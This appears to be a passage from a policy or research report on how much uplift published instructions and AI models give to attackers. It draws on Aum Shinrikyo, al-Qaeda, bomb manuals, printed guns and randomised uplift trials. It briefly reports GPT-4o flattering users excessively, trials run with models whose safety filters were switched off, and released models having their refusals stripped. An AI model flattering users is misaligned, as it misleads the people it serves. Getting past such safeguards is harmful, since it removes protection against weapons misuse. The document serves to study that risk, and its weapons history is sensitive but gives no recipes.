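| Comparing long and short patent secrecy | Later inventions lost while an idea was hidden | Combines lost information with lost patent rights and sales | Probably too high for information alone |

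## What armed groups have done with published instructions

Armed groups rarely publish papers or apply for patents, so counting citations cannot show what they learn from open research. The evidence comes from court records, seized documents and interviews with prisoners. It covers few groups, but some accounts are detailed enough to show what a group managed to do with published material and where it got stuck.

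### Aum Shinrikyo's chemists and biologists

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Their leader, Shoko Asahara, had come to believe that the cult should hasten the end of the world. *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese second edition of a study published in English in 2011, is the most detailed account of the cult's weapons work. Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his team interviewed former members, including some on death row.

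The cult was unusually well placed to use published science. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that it had amassed more than $1 billion. Its scientific leaders included Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology; Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry; a physicist who had done research for a steel company; and a doctor.

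In June 1993 one of the leaders told Tsuchiya that the cult was in danger of a chemical attack and asked him to study the subject. Tsuchiya searched the literature in a university library, settled on sarin, and had made a small amount within about a month of setting up his equipment. Danzig and colleagues concluded that he had cleverly adapted well-known procedures, all derived from German chemistry of the Second World War, and found no evidence that Russia had supplied the method. The police had at first thought he had largely invented it.

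In this case, open literature did give an armed group a dangerous capability. Tsuchiya found the information he lacked in the library and understood it, and the cult could buy the equipment through its own companies. He probably would not have worked it all out alone in a few weeks. But the chemistry was about fifty years old, so restricting new research in the 1990s could not have kept it from him.

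The cult then tried to make 70 tonnes of sarin. It built a factory that the United Nations later valued at $30 million, put about 100 people to work there and declared it finished in September 1993. The factory never produced any sarin. Tomomasa Nakagawa, the doctor among the leaders, blamed the men in charge, who had never run such a large project and tried to scale up a laboratory procedure without changing it. He also thought the cult would have succeeded within a few more years.

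In the meantime the cult used what sarin its laboratory could make. An early attack failed when the truck carrying the sarin caught fire, and one of the attackers needed an antidote to survive. In June 1994 an attack on judges' housing in Matsumoto killed eight people. The cult got rid of most of its stock in early 1995, after newspapers reported traces of sarin near its buildings, so it prepared the batch for the subway attack in two days. That batch was about half as strong as the one used in Matsumoto.

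The biological programme had started earlier and achieved nothing. In 1990 Endo's group brewed hundreds of tonnes of liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin, and released it in and around Tokyo 20 to 40 times. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the cult noticed. One member slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, and neighbours complained about the smell. The bacteria were a vaccine strain and harmed nobody.

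Two former leaders said that everyone involved knew this, but believed Endo had made the strain lethal by genetic engineering. Danzig and colleagues speculate, on fragmentary evidence, that he was trying to follow published research. A professor who had worked on similar techniques told them that even a skilled collaborator had needed six months in a leading laboratory to learn the technique. If Endo was following published research, he had a paper that described the method and still could not carry it out.

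They give four reasons why the chemists got further than the biologists:

- A chemist with ordinary training could learn what he needed from the literature, while growing an unfamiliar organism took more practice.
- Engineers who understand chemical plants are easier to find than those who understand large-scale fermentation.
- The cult could buy chemicals under the cover of a business, but dangerous organisms were hard to obtain without attracting attention.
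- Chemists could soon tell whether they had made what they intended, whereas Endo's group never knew what it had.

When Danzig presented the findings, he said that biologists need a "hands-on feel" for growing bacteria, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

Another explanation is that Tsuchiya was much better at his job than Endo, a virologist working with bacteria. Danzig and his co-authors accept that this played a part. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of their research, thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might do better. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, puts more weight on the difficulty, since the cult failed despite its money, dedicated staff and strong motivation. The comparison rests on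 one chemist and one virologist, so nobody can separate the effect of skill from the effect of difficulty. Secrecy and poor management, which Ouagrham-Gormley blames for such failures, hurt both programmes. The leaders did most of the work themselves, and Asahara gave authority to men who could not judge the technical questions.

Danzig and his co-authors obscured some details in the study and withheld an appendix on how the cult made sarin. Suitable readers can request the appendix.

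### Al-Qaeda's anthrax effort

Al-Qaeda also started from published literature. In 2004 the journalist Alan Cullison published in *The Atlantic* some of the files from a computer that its leaders had used in Kabul. In one, a memo from April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, summarised what he had read about biological and chemical weapons and asked for more references. He admitted that al-Qaeda had become interested because its enemies kept saying how easily such weapons could be made. According to Nakagawa and others, Asahara's own failures had led him to the opposite view, that American warnings about biological weapons were a trick to make terrorists waste their time.

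Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist, rather than relying on reading, would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. He found Abdur Rauf, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research organisation, whose letters American forces later recovered in Afghanistan. Rauf had travelled to Europe, attended scientific meetings, collected papers and books and asked about equipment. His training let him choose and understand the literature, but he could not obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease. He also wanted more money, and the arrangement broke down.

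Al-Qaeda replaced him with Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian who had studied biology in California. The 9/11 Commission reported that he spent several months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar airport. The American invasion that autumn ended the work, and Malaysian police arrested him in December. Investigators found no sign that he had a dangerous strain either.

Al-Qaeda's biological weapons work stopped mainly because the group lacked material that no journal could supply, and then because of the invasion of Afghanistan. It lasted about two and a half years, so it is a poor guide to what a microbiologist with a good library might achieve in ten. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the work had been further along than American intelligence had believed before the invasion, though it did not claim that the group had a weapon.

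While Sufaat's laboratory was being abandoned, someone in the United States mailed letters containing anthrax that killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax for decades in an American army laboratory. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the material came from. If the FBI was right, the only lethal anthrax attack of the period was carried out by a man who had little need of published instructions because he already had a supply of the organism and years of practice.

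### Bomb-making manuals

Far more people have tried to build bombs. After a truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, Congress asked the government how much bomb-making information the public could obtain and whether criminals used it. The Department of Justice (1997) reported that a quick search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications largely about bomb-making, and that a single website listed more than 110 texts.

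Investigators have often found manuals in the homes of bombers and people planning attacks, including some connected with the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Those manuals came from abroad but had been copied from American books. It is less certain how often attackers used the manuals, though a few suspects clearly followed written instructions. In 1995 the FBI arrested members of an Oklahoma group that was building a bomb from a manual. A suspect in Kansas admitted copying his design from a *Reader's Digest* article about a murder investigation, which controls on manuals would not have covered.

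Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators recovered literature that suspects had taken from the internet in at least 30 bombings and four attempted ones. The number means little without a total to compare it with. FBI figures reprinted by the National Academies add up to 9,751 bombings from 1990 to 1995 alone, not counting firebombs:

30 ÷ 9,751 = 0.003, or about 0.3%.

That is a poor estimate of how often manuals helped. It could be too low, because few people were online for most of the period, the 30 leave out printed books, and investigators never solved many of the other cases, or too high, because a suspect may own a manual and not use it. The Department of Justice reported that bombings increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but admitted that it had "no empirical data" on what share of the increase, if any, was due to the information. It still expected manuals to keep playing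 a significant role.

Michael Kenney, a political scientist who studies how militants learn, argued in *Beyond the Internet* (2010) that online manuals do not replace practice. He distinguished *techne*, roughly explicit knowledge, from *mētis*, roughly tacit knowledge. Militants in Western cities can download *techne* but have few places to acquire *mētis* without the police noticing, and Kenney thinks this explains many of their amateurish mistakes.

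Some cases fit the argument that making a working bomb takes hands-on training as well as written instructions. In 2008 Nicky Reilly, who had learned to make bombs from the internet, injured only himself when one went off in the lavatory of a restaurant in Exeter. Two of the four men who bombed London's transport system on 7 July 2005 had trained in Pakistan, and their bombs killed 52 people. Training does not guarantee the skill, however. Two weeks later another group tried to repeat the attack and its bombs failed to explode, although its leader had also been to a camp in Pakistan.

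Others built bombs without attending a training camp. David Copeland, who killed three people with nail bombs in London in 1999, downloaded manuals in an internet café. The brothers who killed three people at the Boston Marathon in 2013 had instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine, though prosecutors suggested in one court filing that they would have found the bombs hard to build without training or help. Anders Breivik, whose bomb killed eight people in Oslo in 2011, taught himself over several months on a rented farm.

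These cases show that an attacker can sometimes get enough practice alone. Copeland gave up his first attempt and switched to something simpler. Breivik had the money, privacy and time to make mistakes, which most of Kenney's militants lacked. Manuals therefore help most when the reader has the means to fail several times and the device is simple enough to get right after a few failures.

The same information was available from so many places that removing one book or website would have made little difference. Congress later passed a law aimed at the writer's intentions instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* explains that it is a crime to distribute such instructions if the person intends them to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that a particular recipient intends to use them for one. Publishing them to the world without that intention remains legal.

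### Printable guns

Someone working from a manual has to do all the work themselves, whereas a 3D printer can shape some of the parts from a published file. This makes it harder to argue that publishing a design does not also spread the skill needed to make it.

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, posted the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department told him to take them down under export-control rules. By then copies were on other websites. The Liberator was a bad weapon and mattered mainly as a demonstration. In 2020 a young German who called himself JStark released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic design meant for people in countries where even gun parts are restricted. It came with a long illustrated guide, and enthusiasts answered builders' questions in online groups, whereas the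 physicists Collins studied had to visit or telephone another laboratory for that kind of help.

A printer makes only some of a gun's parts. The builder still has to make or buy the parts that plastic cannot replace, assemble the gun, correct its faults and find ammunition. In the United States, federal law generally treats only the frame or receiver as the firearm, so a person who prints that part can legally buy most of the others without a background check. There, the published file removes a legal obstacle more than a technical one.

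In October 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with several home-made guns, some with 3D-printed parts. He had published his designs and wanted to prove that improvised weapons worked. The guns jammed repeatedly, and he failed to get through the synagogue's door, but he murdered two people nearby. Rajan Basra of King's College London counted at least nine cases in Europe and Australia between 2019 and 2022 in which extremists or paramilitaries had made 3D-printed guns or tried to. In most of them the police intervened before anyone fired at a person.

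Resistance fighters in Myanmar used printed guns on a larger scale. After the February 2021 military coup, young people who could not get ordinary weapons built FGC-9s and carried them in ambushes. Many switched to better guns once they could capture or buy them. Printed guns were thus most useful to groups with a workshop and volunteers but no arms supplier, much as Shevlane and Dafoe would expect for readers with moderate capabilities.

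American police said that the pistol used to kill Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York in December 2024 was partly printed. Prosecutors charged Luigi Mangione, who pleaded not guilty. Using a printed gun probably made the killing harder to trace, but in a country with hundreds of millions of guns, the killer could almost certainly have got another one. In Japan, where guns are scarce, Tetsuya Yamagami killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 with a gun he had built from ordinary materials after watching online videos. He had no printer, which suggests that a printer is convenient but not essential for making a crude weapon to fire at close range.

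### What a handful of cases can show

Many other cases probably never came to light. In 1993 the police took samples after neighbours complained about Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax, but according to Bleek nobody tested them until after the subway attack. If the cult had broken up in 1994, historians might never have learned that it had a biological programme. Successful attacks can go unrecognised too. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made 751 people ill, and health officials blamed the restaurants' staff for about a year.

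Foiled plots are recorded more often, but nobody knows which of them would have worked. The Oklahoma group had a manual and most of the ingredients it listed, and its bomb might have destroyed a building or done nothing. Police find manuals when they search bombers' homes, but they do not search the homes of the thousands of people who read the same pages out of curiosity, or who tried the instructions once and gave up. Without knowing how many people read a manual, nobody can calculate the chance that a reader becomes a bomber.

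Some accounts have also exaggerated what the cult did. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* traces how false stories about the cult's biological work spread from one account to the next, and concludes that every alleged effort either failed or never took place. Even careful accounts sometimes contradict themselves. Danzig and colleagues write in one place that the cult's small attacks with other chemicals always failed, but their own chronology lists a man killed in one of them in December 1994. They interviewed prisoners for an hour at a time and could not record the conversations, and Endo refused to talk to them. They wrote in their first edition that the sarin factory had produced a small quantity, but withdrew the claim in the second. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) still describes the cult's activities as only partly understood.

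Suppose the record were complete, and that five comparable groups had tried to build a biological weapon able to kill large numbers of people and all had failed. If each had a chance *p* of success, independent of the others, the chance that all five fail is (1 − *p*)⁵. With *p* at 10%, that is

0.9⁵ = 0.59,

so five failures in a row would be the likeliest outcome even if one group in ten could succeed. By the usual statistical standard, which rejects a value of *p* only if it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, five failures cannot exclude any chance below about 45%. It would take about 100 failures to bring that limit down to 3%, and the world has not had anywhere near 100 serious attempts.

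Real groups also differ from one another, and their attempts are not independent. Later groups can read about earlier mistakes, and what they can buy changes. Danzig and his co-authors therefore treat a group's failures as a warning that it may succeed if it persists. By the summer of 1993, Aum Shinrikyo had spent three years and a great deal of money on biological weapons without hurting anybody. An observer might reasonably have dismissed the group, but Tsuchiya made his first sarin that summer.

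## Measuring how much a source of help adds

The historical record contains too few attempts for researchers to tell how much published instructions improved anyone's chances. They can learn more by giving some people a source of help, withholding it from others, setting both groups the same task and comparing the results. Most recent experiments of this kind test AI models, but the method would work just as well for a manual or a set of drawings.

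### Baselines and people

Let p₀ be the share of people who succeed with the baseline, and p₁ the share who succeed when they have the new source as well. Researchers report uplift either as a difference, p₁ − p₀, or as a ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀. Neither number means much until they say what the baseline was and who took part. Here are some imaginary success rates at a difficult laboratory task:

| Person | No help | Internet search | Older AI model | New AI model |
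|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Student | 10% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Expert | 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

The new model doubles the novice's chance of success compared with internet search, but raises it by only a quarter compared with the older model (10 ÷ 8 = 1.25). The ratio cannot be calculated against a baseline of no help, because nobody succeeded without help. Compared with internet search, the new model improves the novice's chance by a larger ratio than the student's (2 against 1.5) but by fewer percentage points (5 against 20). The expert gains little on either measure.

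In a trial by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, the measured benefit of a new model depended heavily on the baseline. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that it measured uplift against the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. Participants in the trial wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus that other scientists had already described in print. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of the report, protocols written with the new model had 4.3 critical failures on average, against 6.6 with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an anonymous summary, gives 11.6 for people who had only the internet. Protocols written with the new model thus had 7.3 fewer critical failures than those written with the internet alone, but only 2.3 fewer than those written with the previous model.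 The older Opus 4.5 had scored 5.6, better than Opus 4.6, so small gaps between models may be noise.

### Marginal risk

Uplift concerns one person's chance at one task. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what already exists without it. Suppose that N people attempt an attack, that each succeeds with probability p, and that each success does harm H. The expected harm is N × p × H, and the marginal risk is

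N₁p₁H₁ − N₀p₀H₀,

where 1 marks the world with the release and 0 the world without it. An uplift trial estimates only the change in p. A release might also raise N by persuading more people that an attack is possible, as its enemies' warnings did with al-Qaeda.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of releasing a model's weights. They wanted anyone who claimed that such a release was dangerous to go through six steps:

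1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found that six had left some of them out. They stressed that these omissions left the studies insufficient to show an added risk, but did not make them wrong. They also applied the steps to two threats themselves, and judged the added risk low for finding software flaws automatically but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open models had already made much easier to produce. The judgement about software flaws concerned the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders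 would continue to have better access to the best tools.

Kapoor and his co-authors did not offer the framework as a complete rule for deciding what to release. It leaves out the benefits of a release, and it cannot deal with threats that nobody has thought of. They do not discuss another weakness. If every developer compares a new model with the models already available, each release can look harmless while their combined effect grows. Five releases that each multiply a novice's chance of success by 1.2 together multiply it by about 2.5 (1.2⁵ = 2.49). Shevlane and Dafoe reject similar reasoning about papers. Comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, avoids the problem.

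### How a trial isolates the effect

People who choose to use an AI model may be more motivated or better trained than those who do not, so a difference in their results may not come from the model. Researchers therefore assign people to groups at random. With enough participants, the groups will be about equally motivated and skilled, and any large difference in results probably comes from the source of help.

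Researchers define the task and what counts as success before they start, so that they aren't tempted to pick whichever measure favours their view. The people who score the results should not know which group produced them. Participants inevitably know whether they have an AI model, which may affect how hard they try.

After the trial, the researchers calculate the difference and the ratio of the success rates, each with a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true values consistent with the data by the usual standard. A small trial gives a wide interval. If the interval for the ratio includes 1, the trial has shown neither that the source helped nor that it was useless.

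### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial tested whether large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, help novices with the sort of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their computers.

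The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They picked materials from a list that included useless ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The main measure, which Hong and his co-authors registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three middle tasks, which formed the core of the process.

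Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together before anyone scored them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial because they had supplied too little DNA for the original mark. They did this before learning who had been in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, paid for some of the work and advised on the design without controlling it. Kathleen Vogel, who had disputed the popular interpretation of the poliovirus experiment, sat on the advisory board.

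Four of the 77 people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the group without it (6.6%).

| Outcome | Difference with AI, in percentage points | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks | −1.4 | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Measuring liquids | +4.2 | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Keeping cells alive | +13.6 | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
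| Producing a virus | +6.3 | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

Every interval includes 1. The clearest sign of a benefit was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are alike.

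The group without AI also shows how far novices can get with published sources. Its members had a fully equipped laboratory, free materials and everything on the public internet, and about one in fifteen completed the core tasks. More than half learned to keep cells alive, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. But everyone in the trial had the internet, so the trial does not measure how many would have succeeded without published sources.

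### What nine completions can show

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. Two more completions in the AI group would have raised its rate to 6 in 77, or 7.8%, and put it ahead.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. All of them overestimated how many novices would finish, and with so few finishers the trial could easily miss a real effect. Its authors calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The odds are the number who succeed divided by the number who fail, so for the group without AI they were

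5 ÷ 71 = 0.070.

Doubling the odds of success gives 0.141, or a success rate of 0.141 ÷ 1.141 = 12.3%. Tripling them gives 0.211, or 17.4%. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, the trial would have missed the effect 64% of the time. It would have missed a rise to 17.4% about one time in four. The result is good evidence against the very large effect the researchers had planned for, but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

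After the trial, Hong's team combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. For the core tasks, the same model gave 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered, but it uses far more than nine successes.

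The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. This suggests that AI helped people start and get further, though it seldom helped them finish. Someone with a year instead of eight weeks might turn that head start into more completed tasks, but the trial could not test this.

The study also left out some of what a real group would have to do, since the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous process. Hong and his co-authors warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate, which for open-weight models would have to include fine-tuning them to cause harm.

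*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, smaller trial at Los Alamos, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with an AI model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without AI, a random split would have put at least three of them in the AI group 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the internet-only group, but its account of the two attempts adds up to two.

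Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and record in detail where people get stuck and how the AI helps them. In an early version of their study, for example, a model repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have. Observations like these help to explain a result, but a government still needs larger trials to learn whether AI makes success 10% or ten times more likely.

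### Trials of written plans

The first studies by AI researchers compared written plans. In 2024 RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with an AI model and the internet and some with the internet alone, and experts judged whether the plans could work. The same year OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither study found a statistically significant effect, and Kapoor and his co-authors cited both as evidence that language models added little to what people could find online. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models several generations old.

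By 2025, developers' own trials gave different results. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with such a trial. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that these trials showed notable uplift. According to an online summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave significant help, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

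The 2026 trials used stronger models and better-qualified people. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to construct catastrophic scenarios with the help of Mythos Preview, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Experts who tested the model could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. The company concluded that the model mainly strengthens abilities people already have.

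For its next model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported in June 2026 on a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three with only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better, but ten people cannot give a precise estimate. In a separate exercise with a beneficial purpose, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, designed ways to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI, but the pairs needed 16 hours. With eight-hour days that is

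72.5 × 8 ÷ 16 = 36 times as fast.

Nobody did the exercise without AI, so the 72.5 days is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the exercise cannot show how far ahead the specialists would have been without the model. Anthropic nevertheless treats Mythos 5 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

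### From written answers to laboratory work

Developers and governments rely heavily on benchmarks (standard sets of questions for AI models) and on written plans, because both are cheaper and safer than laboratory trials. It is still disputed whether these measures predict what a person can do in a laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four benchmarks that experts had taken, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The design was weaker than Hong's because the ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between having AI and not having it instead of being assigned at random.

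Both trials compared novices who had mid-2025 AI models with novices who had only the internet. One measured how accurately participants answered questions and the other whether they completed tasks, so the ratios of 4.16 and 1.42 are not strictly comparable. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that AI helped much more with work on a computer than with work in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reaches the same conclusion.

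Such a gap is unsurprising because experts write most benchmark questions and use the right technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In Hong's trial the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others but got the right ones at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Participants with AI also lost confidence in its usefulness over the weeks.

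Another weakness of written plans is that a grader can judge only whether they look feasible. The chemists who tested Mythos 5 told Anthropic that it stated quantities just as confidently when it had invented them as when it had found them in a source. Some of its instructions for larger-scale production, the stage at which Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme stalled, would still have needed a trained chemist.

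Other evidence suggests that the gap may close. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices who used them, so the novices were probably not getting all the help the models could give. People may learn to ask better questions, although in Hong's trial those who used AI most were no better at keeping cells alive. Brent and McKelvey doubt that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier, and the novices who learned to keep cells alive without a mentor give that view some support. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey also object that developers' benchmarks do not resemble what a motivated person has to do.

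Machines can also do some of the physical lab work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA. This shows that good performance on the computer can carry over to physical work, at least for a routine task in a laboratory that already has the robot.

Benchmarks probably predict success better for some parts of the work than for others. Choosing DNA sequences and materials depends mostly on knowledge, and the models of 2025 gave their users poor help with it. A better model could therefore improve results on that task considerably. Benchmark scores have kept rising. On one test of virology problems, *RSP Evaluations* reports scores of 0.574 for Mythos Preview, 0.483 for its predecessor and 0.221 for human experts. Keeping cells uncontaminated depends more on practice, so a higher score is weak evidence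 that a model's users would succeed at it.

Repeating Hong's trial with current models would be the best way to check, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published such a trial. It would also need to be larger. With the thresholds that Hong's team used, the number of people required in each group is roughly

n = 8.57 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)².

The trial's planned rates of 18.8% and 40.4% require about 72 people in each group, close to the target of 75. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 350 in each group, more than four times as many as the trial had. In September 2026 MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment of its newer model Mythos 5.1, urged the company to expand its trials with people and bring in outside evaluators.

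## How a released AI model differs from a design or a diagram

In most of the trials, participants used AI models that ran on the developers' computers. An open-weight model is distributed much like a published drawing, as a file that people download and keep. But nobody learns anything by reading the billions of numbers in the file, which are useful because a computer can use them to run the model.

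Whether this makes a released model more dangerous than a drawing depends on whether the model improves the reader's understanding or reduces the other resources the reader needs.

### Six properties of a released model

A design describes an object that somebody still has to make, whereas a model can do the job itself if the job consists of writing text, code or commands for another computer. A user can ask for a program and get it without being able to write or understand it. For jobs like this the model replaces skilled workers, so the user needs fewer resources as well as less understanding. For work done by hand it can only give instructions, as a manual does, unless the user has a laboratory robot for it to control.

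A model also answers follow-up questions and adapts its answers to the person asking, which improves understanding if the answers are right. The engineers who received A. Q. Khan's centrifuge plans had no such help when they wondered why a part had a particular thickness. But a model trained on the laser literature of 1971 would probably have repeated the mistaken belief that the electrodes needed a precise shape, because nobody had yet written down that a rough shape would work. The novices in Hong's trial received wrong DNA sequences from their models, and novices are the least likely to notice such errors.

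Altering a design safely requires some grasp of why it works. The owner of a model can improve it at a task without understanding how it works inside, by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning does require suitable examples, computing power and some skill in machine learning. A model's abilities can therefore improve after release. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai said that its GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. Z.ai had already released GLM-5.2 openly, so another company with equally good engineers could have started from nearly the same place.

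Two more properties matter mainly when comparing released models with closed ones. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), developers cannot monitor how people use a released model or take it back. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to its closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively, it returned to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. People can also remove a released model's built-in refusals or download a copy with the refusals already removed.

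A released AI model can be used in private and cannot be recalled, but the same is true of published instructions and designs. Nobody watches a person read a bomb-making manual at home, and the files for printable guns stayed online after their author took them down. These properties make help safer to obtain, though they don't improve the reader's understanding or supply a missing resource. When Zawahiri wanted advice on anthrax, he had to approach a scientist, who might have informed on him.

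The last property, unlike the others, makes a model harder to use than a diagram, because a model needs computing power to run. More computing also produces better results. The Decoder reports that in a study by Lyptus Research, one budget let the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex handle hacking tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours, and a budget five times larger let it handle tasks that take 10.5 hours. The biggest open models need expensive servers, and a group that rents them from a company gives up some of its secrecy. But this barrier falls quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in its list of findings *Open-weight models* that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year.

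| Property of a released model | Does a design share it? | Understanding | Other resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs tasks on a computer | No | The user needs less | Replaces skilled work on a computer, but not work by hand |
| Answers questions | No | Better, if the answers are right | No direct change |
| Can be trained further | Partly | Can improve | Needs data, computing and some skill |
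| Runs unobserved | Yes | No change | No change, but less risk of exposure |
| Cannot be recalled | Yes | No change | No change |
| Needs computing power | No | No change | Adds a requirement |

### Hacking, biology and nuclear weapons

The imaginary armed group in the first section had a 0.90 chance of lacking the knowledge, a 0.10 chance of understanding it and a 0.02 chance of having the rest, which gave 0.2%. Suppose that a released model raises the chance of understanding to 0.50. If the weapon needs a workshop and rare materials, the result is

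0.90 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.9%.

If the group wants to break into a computer network, the rest is mainly a computer and an internet connection. Put the chance of having those, and of using them competently, at 0.50:

0.90 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 22.5%.

The numbers are as invented as before. They illustrate why the same improvement in understanding does much more where little else is missing.

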